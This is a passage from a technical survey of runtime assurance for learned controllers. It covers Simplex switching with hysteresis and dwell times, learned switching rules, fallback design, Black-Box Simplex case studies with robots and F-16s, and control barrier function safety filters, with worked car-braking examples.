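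The drawback of an unlatched design is chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the monitor uses a conservative braking figure of 5 m/s² and the car's brakes deliver 6, with no delay. While the fallback brakes, the car slows faster than calculated, so the calculated margin grows. After about half a second, the margin is large enough for the monitor to accept one more acceleration command from the network. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, the margin disappears, and full braking resumes. This repeats several times before the car stops. Every cycle satisfies the proof, but passengers would find the ride intolerable. Hobbs and colleagues also mention wear on the actuators and interruptions to other equipment.

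Hysteresis prevents this by setting the threshold for returning control further from danger than the threshold for taking it. At 20 m/s, for example, the fallback might take over at 41.5 m and give control back only if the gap grew to 50 m, perhaps because the obstacle was a car that started moving.

A minimum dwell time requires each controller to stay in charge for a certain period after a switch. In the theory of switched systems, two controllers that are each stable alone can still make a machine unstable if they alternate quickly, because each switch may add energy before the active controller has removed what was there. The dwell time gives the active controller time to reduce that energy before the next switch.

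Only the fallback should have a minimum dwell time, meaning a period it must stay in control after a switch. The induction allows the fallback to act from any state in the safe set, so keeping it in control longer than necessary can't invalidate the safety proof. A minimum dwell time for the primary controller could, because the monitor might need to reject the primary controller's very next command.

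### A release rule without dwell times

Jäger and colleagues replace the waiting time with a condition on the state. Their robot must stay within 1 m of its path. Around the path they construct an ellipse of small sideways and heading errors, $x^\top P x \le c$, within which they have proved that the fallback steadily reduces an energy-like quantity, whatever the curvature of the path. The fallback returns control once

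$$x^\top P x \le \alpha c,$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 1. A value below 1 leaves a margin between the release point and the edge of the ellipse.

They argue that dwell times are unnecessary because the same energy function works for every curvature, so the fallback remains stable however quickly the path changes. That argument doesn't cover switching between the fallback and the neural network, since no one has shown that the network also reduces the energy. The robot still relies on the check in each cycle for protection against a bad network, but the printed algorithm skips that check for the first command after a release. The release region therefore has to be far enough inside the safe set that one bad command, lasting 0.05 s, can't take the robot out of the set.

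The design also uses two fallback controllers, one that aims for 1.0 m/s and can recover from more states, and one that aims for 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The monitor accepts a command from the network if either fallback could recover afterwards, so the network keeps control for longer. During a recovery, the safety layer may switch from the 1.0 m/s fallback to the 1.5 m/s one but never back, which prevents chattering between them.

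In simulations that matched the design model, the primary controller's steering was reversed for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs. Looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.97 m from the path. Having both fallbacks available gave the primary controller slightly more freedom, as the safety layer took over at an average deviation of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each fallback alone.

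The physical robot did much worse with a one-step prediction. Jäger and colleagues drove it around circles of three sizes, injected faults, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the state before testing that predicted state. The table below shows the totals from their results for each fallback alone and for the two together.

| Prediction | Takeovers | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
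|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The likely reason, as with the car's 41.5 m, is that the design model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot took longer to recover than the model predicted. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which compensated for the slower recovery, but the right prediction length had to be found by trial. The paper proposes including the missing effects in the offline verification instead. All three violations at 0.5 s occurred in the setup with both fallbacks, when the safety layer went straight to the faster one.

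The choice of $\alpha$ made almost no difference. In a more realistic simulation with a prediction of 0.5 s, changing it from 0.8 to 1.0 altered the average deviation by at most 0.07 m. For this robot, the timing of the takeover mattered far more than the timing of the return. In a test on an urban track, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove three runs with a prediction of 0.6 s. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate.

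### Missed dangers and needless takeovers

A monitor can miss a danger and leave the primary controller in charge, or it can intervene when safety does not require it, which is called a nuisance intervention. With an exact model and perfect measurements, a monitor could catch every danger. In practice, engineers add margins to reduce missed dangers, and every margin adds nuisance interventions.

Suppose a network keeps a vehicle at 20 m/s and plans to command full braking 40 m from an obstacle. Allowing for the brake delay, the vehicle would stop with 2.7 m to spare. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 41.5 m takes over just before the network would have braked. Given the network's plan, this is a nuisance intervention, but there is no reason to design the monitor to rely on that plan.

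The same trade-off arose when the robot's monitor estimated the curvature of the path by fitting a circle to nearby points. Using many points filtered out noise but could hide a sharp bend, so the monitor might miss a danger. With fewer points, the estimate followed bends accurately but was sensitive to noise. Jäger and colleagues used few points in the ideal simulation and many on the real robot.

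Whether a missed takeover is worse than an unnecessary one depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which must not miss a person in the way. Reopening them needlessly does little harm, and people can usually take the stairs. In a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary takeover can interrupt a mission, and pilots who distrust the system may switch it off and lose its protection altogether. In the requirements for the F-16's ground collision system, doing no harm and not interfering therefore rank above preventing collisions. For example, the system does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. These exceptions are sensible, but the inductive safety argument does not hold while they apply, because the fallback is unavailable.

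Researchers measure intrusiveness in several ways.

- Activation time counts the seconds or control steps for which the fallback is in charge. Miller and colleagues report the complement, the share of time for which the primary controller is in use.
- Control magnitude measures how far the safety layer changes the command.
- The volume of the safe set indicates how much room the primary controller has.
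- Time available measures how much longer the system could have waited before a recovery became impossible. The F-16 programme treats a takeover with less than 1.5 s available as free of nuisance, a figure based on tests with pilots.

These measures mean little without a measure of safety, because a monitor that never intervenes gets a perfect score for activation time. Miller and colleagues therefore also report the shortest time to collision during a run. Plotting both kinds of measure across a range of thresholds is even more informative, because it shows whether one monitor is better than another or just more cautious.

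Adding recovery manoeuvres can reduce nuisance interventions without increasing risk. If an aircraft can escape by climbing or by turning, the monitor can wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it. More manoeuvres require more verification, since each has to be safe from wherever it might begin.

### Learning when to switch

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, to find the switching rule. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a rule for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback switched off the rotors and opened a parachute, which then stayed open, so the system could never return control.

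The reward was −1 for leaving the box and $-\alpha$ for opening the parachute (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the robot's release margin). If the parachute reliably keeps the drone inside, $\alpha = 0.1$ makes it worth opening when the chance of leaving the box would otherwise exceed about one in ten. The designer sets the balance between missed dangers and needless deployments by choosing $\alpha$.

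Lazarus and colleagues did not use a neural network for the rule because neural networks are hard to verify. The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the rule used only nine: three distances to the edges of the box, three components of velocity, two of wind, and whether the parachute was open. It multiplied these by learned weights to score each action, then chose the action with the higher score.

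Training was difficult because a learner of this kind normally tries random actions. If it has a 1% chance of opening the parachute at each step, fewer than one flight in a hundred lasts 500 steps. In the first attempts, the parachute opened on every flight, so the learner had no completed missions to learn from. The researchers solved this by first training it on flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

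Lazarus and colleagues then compared the two rules in random winds strong enough to carry an unprotected drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights. At the same deployment rate, the learned rule kept the drone inside more often across the range of settings. They plot the results but give no figures for the gain. An advantage is plausible, since the fixed-distance rule treats a drone flying along the edge the same as one flying towards it. However, the fixed-distance rule was a weak baseline because it ignored speed, which even the stopping-distance test for the car takes into account.

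Miller and colleagues tried to learn a rule that is provably safe. They reward each step on which the primary controller is in use and penalise unsafe states so heavily that no later reward can make up for one. If the largest reward per step is $r_{\max}$, each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the machine has $n$ possible states, the penalty is

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

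A run can collect at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in reward. A fixed rule on a deterministic machine must begin to repeat itself within $n$ steps, so if it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within those steps. Even after discounting, the penalty is then larger than any reward the run could collect, so every unsafe run has a negative total. If the best possible rule has a total of zero or more, it is therefore safe, and it also uses the primary controller as much as possible.

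The theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. The penalty is also impractical for large machines. For a machine with a million states, and with the value $\gamma = 0.995$ that Miller and colleagues used, it would have more than 2,000 digits. They replaced $n$ with the length of a training run, at most 400 steps, which brings the penalty down to about −1,500. They then trained neural networks of half a million to two million parameters and kept the best performer among those that were safe in evaluation. In one scenario, training produced a safe rule only with a larger network.

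In tests, the learned rules never caused a violation, even from starting positions absent from training. They often increased use of the primary controller by more than 50% compared with the two monitors that looked ahead for violations. The reach-tube monitor sometimes allowed more use of it than the learned rules did in the scenarios with a ground obstacle and with a fleet of four followers. In most scenarios, neither comparison monitor checked whether recovery was possible, so the results do not show how much a learned rule improves on a sound region-based switch.

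Learned switching rules lose the guarantee of safety with any primary controller. Miller and colleagues train their rule with one primary controller, so it may depend on how that controller behaves. After retraining the controller, engineers would have to test the switching rule again, which removes much of the benefit of separating the two. The rule of Lazarus and colleagues has the same limitation. Its weights are easy to inspect, but the paper leaves the safety of the complete system to future work.

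A designer could keep the guarantee by using a learned rule only within the limits set by a region-based or simulation-based check. The learned rule could then switch to the fallback early, or decide how long to keep it in control, without affecting the proof. It could not let the primary controller operate when the check requires the fallback.

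## The fallback controller

The safety proof for a switching monitor assumes that the fallback works from every state in which the primary controller may operate, and that the recovery ends somewhere the machine can stay. Full braking meets both conditions for the car. A fallback that changes lanes and parks on the hard shoulder works only where there is a shoulder and a free lane, so the monitor would have to switch to it before the car passed the last such place.

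A fallback should also depend on less than the primary controller does, because the fault that disables one may disable the other. A car can brake in its lane without a map, but to steer to the shoulder it needs to see the lane markings, which it may have just lost sight of. The fallback should also need little computing power, since Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety functions may have to run on older aircraft models. This favours simple recoveries such as climbing or turning at a fixed rate. Engineers can verify a short list of these in advance, and pilots trust manoeuvres that resemble their own training. The F-16's ground collision system uses just one, a roll to wings level and a pull-up.

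The recovery must not create a new hazard. The F-16 requirements prohibit any recovery that would leave the aircraft uncontrollable. The system must not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow, or after a failure in a subsystem that the recovery relies on. If the inertial navigation system is faulty, for example, the recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

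### Where a recovery can end

Each kind of vehicle has its own backup set, and each set is safe indefinitely only under some condition.

| Vehicle | Backup set | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Standing still | A place where a stationary car is safe |
| Multicopter | Hovering, or standing on the ground | Battery charge, or a landing site |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling | Clear airspace and fuel |
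| Spacecraft near a target | A closed path around the target | An accurate velocity |

Circling takes a lot of room. The radius is the speed divided by the rate of turn, so a jet flying at 246 m/s and turning at 3 degrees per second needs a circle 9.4 km across. The jet can circle only until its fuel runs low, so circling mainly gives a person time to find a better solution.

A spacecraft can wait much longer. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use "parking orbits" that need no fuel. Let $x$ be the spacecraft's height above the target, $y$ its distance ahead of the target along the orbit, and $n$ the angular speed of the orbit. In the orbital plane, the spacecraft repeats an ellipse around the target if

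$$\dot{x} = \tfrac{n}{2}\,y, \qquad \dot{y} = -2n\,x.$$

With their value of $n$, 0.001027 radians per second, one circuit takes 102 minutes. The velocity has to be accurate because, by the same equations of motion, an error of 1 cm/s in $\dot{y}$ makes the spacecraft drift about 180 m along the orbit on every circuit. The fallback therefore needs either an occasional correction or an ellipse large enough to absorb the drift.

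### Verified in advance or checked in operation

The classical approach is to verify the fallback before the machine runs. The standards body ASTM requires this verification to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. If the machine's equations and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a suitable fallback and switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) say in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no such direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which has limited the use of Simplex.

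The Black-Box Simplex design does not need its fallback to be verified. The fallback proposes a plan, which is a complete sequence of commands, and a trusted checker decides whether to accept it. A plan is permanently safe if, under any permitted disturbance, the machine satisfies every rule while it carries out the plan and then repeats the plan's last command forever. Each control cycle has four steps.

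1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The checker simulates the plan. If it is permanently safe, the checker stores it in place of the old plan. If it is not, or if time runs out, the checker keeps the old plan.
4. The checker sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the checker keeps it and repeats it.

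Suppose the car is 36.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its network again commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The fallback controller produces a plan to accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake fully and keep the brakes on. The car would begin braking 34.5 m from the obstacle and needs 34.0 m to stop, so the checker accepts the plan and the car accelerates. In the next cycle the network outputs the same command, but the car would now begin braking 32.5 m away and need 34.7 m, so the checker rejects the new plan. The car instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is full braking, and stops half a metre short of the obstacle, even if both controllers have stopped running by then.

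The safety proof is another induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. The checker can replace it only with another permanently safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. So if the first stored plan was permanently safe, the machine always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, argue that one safe plan from the starting state should be much easier to supply than a controller that is safe from every state the primary controller might reach. For a parked car, that plan can be to stay parked.

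A checker that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The primary controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves a recovery possible, the fallback finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every such plan. Real fallbacks and checkers will not fully meet these conditions. An unreliable fallback reduces performance but not safety, which depends on the checker.

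### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start at equal intervals around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. Both controllers use model predictive control, which plans ahead by numerical optimisation, here over ten steps of 0.3 s. The primary controller minimises a function that rises as robots approach each other or move away from their targets. The fallback also keeps the robots apart, but directs them out of the circle. Mehmood and colleagues made both controllers unreliable by stopping the optimisation early.

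With seven robots, the fallback's plan at the eleventh step would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The checker rejected it, and all seven robots followed the stored plan to safety. With twelve robots, the checker rejected plans ten times, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

That successful run with twelve robots was not typical. When Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the test, only 8% of the robots reached or came close to their targets. If one robot's new path was unsafe, the checker rejected the whole group's plan, and every robot headed out of the circle. The primary controller then took over again and brought them back, and the cycle repeated without progress.

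They addressed this with command blending, which mixes old and new plans. If the new joint plan fails the check, the checker replaces one robot's part with that robot's part of the stored plan and checks again, continuing with other robots if necessary. In the worst case it uses the complete stored plan, which is already known to be safe. The repeated checks take more time, but the proof still holds.

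| Robots | Success without blending | Success with blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

According to the paper, each test ran 20 times, but the averages and standard deviations without blending exactly match five complete successes in twelve runs for 11 robots and one in twelve for 12 robots. This discrepancy hardly matters because the difference between the methods is so large.

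### F-16s on crossing paths

The second case study simulates groups of F-16s that start around a large circle and fly towards its centre at 246 m/s. The primary controller is an ordinary autopilot that would make them all collide there. The fallback controller uses neural networks that are compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's original decision table took up hundreds of gigabytes.

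There were good reasons not to trust these networks. Nobody had proved the original system correct, and compression loses detail. Most analysis of the system had considered only two aircraft. The system assumes that an aircraft begins turning immediately, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. Mehmood and colleagues compared using the networks directly with using them to propose plans every two seconds. The checker required 1,500 ft (457 m) of horizontal separation.

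| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both Black-Box Simplex and the networks alone were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course. With fifteen, the aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. Sheikhi and colleagues also report that, in a test with seven, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 ft of each other. Black-Box Simplex avoided collisions with the limit set at 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft. Changing the limit meant changing only the checker, whereas the networks would have needed retraining.

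These simulations do not show that the check is fast enough for fifteen aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues report that their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a 30-second recovery for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds, four times the interval between decisions. Faster code or parallel computing could close the gap. Late checks would not make the aircraft unsafe, but Sheikhi and colleagues consider the design unsuitable when checks are often late, because the aircraft would keep falling back on old plans.

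### What still has to be trusted

In Black-Box Simplex, safety depends mostly on the checker rather than the fallback, and the robot study shows how easily a checker can be wrong. To establish that a plan is safe forever, the study's checker confirms that the robots' straight paths after the last step do not cross. But two robots could approach each other on parallel paths one unit apart, which never cross, and pass closer than the 1.7-unit minimum. This probably did not happen in the simulations because the fallback sends robots outwards. The safety theorem is supposed to hold for any fallback, but with this checker it does not.

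The aircraft checker uses a better test, which requires a plan to end with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. For two aircraft flying straight at constant speed, the squared distance between them at time $t$ is $|p + qt|^2$, where $p$ is their relative position and $q$ their relative velocity. This quadratic curves upwards, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing.

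The checker also needs a correct model of the machine and its surroundings. In the F-16 study, the checker used the same model as the simulated aircraft, so its predictions had no modelling error. It also approved one joint plan for the whole group, and the guarantee would not cover an outside aircraft that flew through the group. For uncertain systems, the checker has to compute a reach tube, the set of states the system could reach over the course of the plan. This took about 2 ms for seven robots with random disturbances. A stored sequence of commands can't react to such disturbances, so the range of possible states widens as the plan goes on. A fallback that responds to the current state can keep that range narrower.

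The trusted part also includes the memory that holds the plan, the route from that memory to the actuators, and any low-level controller that carries out the commands. Mehmood and colleagues, like Sha, suggest using separate hardware to protect the trusted part from crashes in the untrusted controllers. Black-Box Simplex is most useful when checking one recovery is much easier than proving that a controller always finds one. Jäger and colleagues agree that it gives the primary controller the most freedom, but warn that it may miss deadlines on small onboard computers.

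### Two dangers at once

Recovering from one danger can lead to another, so a state that is safe with respect to each danger separately may not be safe with respect to both. Suppose a lorry is following the car 10 m behind, also at 20 m/s, and can brake at only 4 m/s². If both start braking together, the lorry needs 50 m to stop, so it will hit the car unless the car travels at least 40 m before stopping. A monitor that checks only for a collision with the obstacle would not start braking until the gap ahead is about 36 m. By then, the car cannot avoid both collisions by braking. A monitor that checks for both collisions would start braking at 5 m/s² when the obstacle is 40 m away.

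An integrated design looks for one recovery that satisfies all the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, which combines protection against hitting the ground and other aircraft. When another aircraft is on a collision course, the system rules out any escape manoeuvre that would fly into the ground. It can find solutions that two separate systems would miss, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

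NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) uses a network of separate monitors instead. *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* describes the aim as giving predictable, rule-based systems authority over machine-learning components, so that those components could meet a lower level of certification. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one monitor that covers everything. Each monitor sends a request for a type of manoeuvre, along with the consequence of not performing it. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious consequence, and another component translates that monitor's request into autopilot commands.

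The ranking comes from fixed rules. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* puts protecting people first, then protecting property, then completing the mission. An uncrewed aircraft may even be sacrificed to avoid a piloted one. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* therefore classes a midair collision as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property.

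Suppose an aircraft under EVAA is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the airspace it may use. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system might avoid the ground first and respond to the geofence only afterward, when the aircraft may already have crossed it. An integrated system could choose a climb that stays inside the boundary, or start turning earlier. Briefly crossing into airspace over an empty field matters less than a crash, but crossing into an airport's approach path could endanger an airliner.

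Ranking monitors by importance weakens the formal guarantee of every monitor except the highest-ranked one, because each guarantee assumes that the monitor's recovery can start on time. A lower-ranked monitor's recovery can't start while a more important monitor has control, and by the time it can, the system may be in a state from which that recovery no longer works.

NASA tested this conflict in flight in 2017, leaving the monitors unintegrated to see how they would interact. A small drone followed waypoints near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone while the waypoint follower, the geofence monitor and the ground collision monitor shared control. Skoog lists the test as an accomplishment but gives no separation distances. His diagram of the next version includes a list of "non-viable maneuvers", ordered by consequence. This suggests that one monitor can rule out another's manoeuvre, which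 would recover some of the benefit of integration. NASA later moved development to simulators when the pandemic interrupted flight testing. Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA delivered the software to several other agencies for possible military and civil use.

### From reduced performance to a full stop

Many faults do not justify the most drastic recovery. If a car's sensors lose range in fog, the car can slow from 20 to 10 m/s, which cuts its stopping distance from 33.3 m to 8.3 m and lets it continue with a much shorter view of the road. If the sensors get worse, the car can pull over, and if it can no longer find the edge of the road, it can stop where it is.

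Dunlap and colleagues set out such a sequence for spacecraft. Plan A is the primary controller, and Plan B is an unlatched safety layer that corrects or replaces individual commands. If Plan B is not enough, or an operator wants to investigate strange behaviour, Plan C switches to a latched fallback, which might hold the spacecraft in a parking orbit. Plan D acts immediately to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for example by entering sun-safe mode, in which a spacecraft typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions.

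Each plan must hand over control while the next one can still work. If reaching a parking orbit takes fuel, Plan B must leave enough to get there. The later plans should also depend on fewer working parts. EVAA has a second switch for when its data or components become unreliable, so that the safety monitors can keep working during an emergency. Hook and Skoog note that these emergency systems offer a different degree of certainty from the normal ones.

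### The cost of a cautious fallback

The primary controller can operate only where the fallback could take over, so a weak fallback limits even an excellent primary controller. Suppose a car's sensors have a range of 60 m. Ignoring delays, the car can stop within that distance from a speed of at most $\sqrt{2 \times b \times 60}$, where $b$ is the fallback's deceleration. This gives 26.8 m/s for a deceleration of 6 m/s², 19.0 m/s for 3 m/s² and 15.5 m/s for 2 m/s². A fallback that brakes gently for the passengers' comfort would therefore make the car drive more slowly, even on trips when the fallback never acts.

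An overcautious estimate of what the fallback can do has the same effect, which is one reason Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two fallbacks. Mehmood and colleagues warn against relying solely on a fallback controller that is proven only near a resting point, because the machine could then never leave that small region. They suggest a fallback that first returns the machine to the region and then hands over to the proven controller.

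The car's designers could similarly calculate the safe set using full braking but have the fallback brake gently whenever there is room. If the network failed when the car was 100 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop it in 80 m. Full braking would remain available if the obstacle were closer than expected.

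## Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch sends the car either the network's command or the fallback's, while a safety filter can send any command in between. Many filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

### The barrier condition

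Take a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, such as the car's margin $d - v^2/12$. Nagumo's theorem restricts the command only at the edge, where $h$ must not fall. That is awkward to use in practice because the edge has no thickness, and a computer that checks ten times a second could find the machine on one side and then on the other. The barrier condition therefore applies throughout the safe set and becomes stricter towards the edge:

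$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The rate constant $\gamma$ limits how fast the machine may use up its margin. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a machine that always uses up its margin as fast as allowed loses 63% of what remains every second, and the margin never quite reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of $h$ that equals zero at $h = 0$ in place of $\gamma h$.

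If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does for the car, each such condition is a linear limit on the command, $a_i(x)u + b_i(x) \ge 0$. In every control cycle the filter looks for the closest command within the actuator limits $U$ that satisfies all of them:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } a_i(x)u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

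This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The filter is sound if commands that satisfy the limits keep the machine in the safe set, and if every state in that set has at least one available command that satisfies them. The first property follows from Nagumo's theorem, since $\gamma h$ is zero at the edge of the safe set. The second depends on the choice of $h$. It holds for the car because full braking keeps $h$ constant, which the barrier condition always permits inside the safe set.

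### The filtered car

The car's margin changes at the rate $-v - uv/6$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le -6 + \frac{6\gamma h}{v}.$$

At 20 m/s with $\gamma = 1$, the limit is $-6 + 6h/20$. With one command and one limit, the filter needs no solver and takes the smaller of the network's command and the limit. The table shows the command sent to the car at 20 m/s if the network outputs 2 m/s², ignoring delays. Negative values are braking.

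| Distance to obstacle | Filter, $\gamma = 1$ | Filter, $\gamma = 4$ | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 m | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 m | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 35 m | −5.5 | −4 | 2 |
| 33.3 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The filter with $\gamma = 1$ begins to alter the request just inside 60 m, and the filter with $\gamma = 4$ just inside 40 m. The switch leaves the request unchanged until 33.3 m and then brakes fully.

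The filter gives a much more comfortable ride than a switch. If the car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network keeps commanding 2 m/s² of acceleration, the filter with $\gamma = 1$ moves smoothly to about 3 m/s² of braking over the first second, and braking peaks at about 5.4 m/s². A switch would let the car accelerate to 21.9 m/s, then instantly brake at 6 m/s² when the obstacle is 40 m away.

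The gentle response depends on a small rate constant. In the first example of a control cycle, the filter that braked at only 1 m/s² from 35 m away corresponds to $\gamma = 10$ per second. That filter lets the car use up its whole margin in one 0.1-second cycle, after which only full braking is safe, so it behaves almost like a switch. With a larger constant, the car could leave the safe set between two checks.

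In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) see this kind of tuning as the advantage of barrier functions over older filters based on safe sets, which typically intervene only at the boundary of the set. They build a barrier function directly from a convex safe set, so that one parameter sets how aggressively the filter intervenes.

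### How minimal is "minimally invasive"?

Engineers often describe these filters as minimally invasive. Hobbs and colleagues use the term to mean that the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier constraints. This change can be larger than safety requires. At 50 m and 20 m/s, for example, the car could safely accelerate for another cycle, but the filter with $\gamma = 1$ makes it brake.

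Suppose a competent network cruises at 20 m/s and plans to brake at 5 m/s² from 45 m away, which would stop the car 5 m short of the obstacle. Neither a switch nor the filter with $\gamma = 4$ would intervene, but the filter with $\gamma = 1$ would start slowing the car at 53.3 m. That is a nuisance intervention by the definition used for switches, although a mild one. Lowering the rate constant $\gamma$ makes interventions gentler but more frequent.

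The smallest change at each moment may also not add up to the smallest change over a whole journey. A drone heading for an obstacle might need one small sideways correction early on or a series of large ones later, and an ordinary filter does nothing until the barrier condition forces it to. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network to estimate $W(x)$, the total of the squared corrections still to come from state $x$ if the filter chooses well. Their filter favours commands for which

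$$\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 + W(x_{\text{next}}) - W(x) \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. A command that raises the expected cost of later corrections counts as expensive even if it needs no correction now. The filter may exceed the tolerance at a penalty, but it may never break the barrier condition, so a bad estimate cannot make the machine unsafe.

The filter was tested on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. Over 100 starting conditions not used for training or tuning, the mean total correction was about half that of a conventional barrier filter, and three separately trained networks gave consistent results. However, the estimate applies to one fixed primary controller, which in this test was a simple hand-designed one. If engineers retrained a learned primary controller, the safety argument would still hold, but they would probably have to retrain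 the estimate to keep the benefit.

### Filtering with a simulated fallback

If no formula for $h$ is known, the filter can simulate the fallback, as a switch does, and set $h$ to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. For the car, the smallest margin is the gap left when it stops, so $h$ is again $d - v^2/12$.

A switch only has to check whether the simulated path is safe, but a filter must also calculate how changing the current command would change that path, which takes more work. Hobbs and colleagues give the following procedure.

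1. Simulate the fallback from the current state and store points along the path.
2. For each point, calculate how far it would move if the current state changed slightly. With $n$ state variables, this takes a matrix of $n^2$ numbers.
3. Turn each point into a linear limit on the present command, and add a limit that makes the path end in the backup set.
4. Solve the quadratic program.

In one example, a rotating spacecraft, the simulated path lasts 3 seconds and has 61 points, spaced 0.05 seconds apart. The calculation differentiates the fallback controller, so the controller must be smooth. A controller whose output cuts off sharply at the actuator limit has to be replaced with one whose output levels off gradually.

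The matrices become a burden for complicated machines, with 16 entries per point for four state variables and 169 for thirteen. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid them by blending the two controllers' commands:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_b.$$

The fallback's weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the vehicle approaches the edge of the safe set. If a car's network requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², a weight of one half makes the car brake at 2 m/s². Blending requires neither derivatives nor a solver, but the resulting command is generally not the safe command closest to the network's request. At the edge the fallback acts alone, which is all Nagumo's theorem requires. In flight tests on a modified F-16, the method kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 scenarios, even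 when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Jäger and colleagues still consider blended designs challenging to verify because control passes continuously from one controller to the other.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a fallback controller for the whole recovery, because it plans a new recovery in each cycle. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out the basic form, which borrows the planning method of model predictive control:

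$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to } x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\; x_i \in C,\; u_i \in U,\; x_N \in S_b.$$

The objective contains only the first command. The filter includes the other commands to show that a recovery exists after the first. The machine carries out the first command, and the filter plans again.

If the solver finds no plan, the filter solves the same problem with a horizon one step shorter, then two steps shorter if the next attempt at a full plan also fails. When the model is exact, the remainder of the last successful plan is always a solution to the shorter problem. After $N$ failures in a row, the machine should have reached the backup set, where a simple verified controller takes over. The same reasoning applies to the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, but here an optimiser finds the recovery instead of an untrusted fallback.

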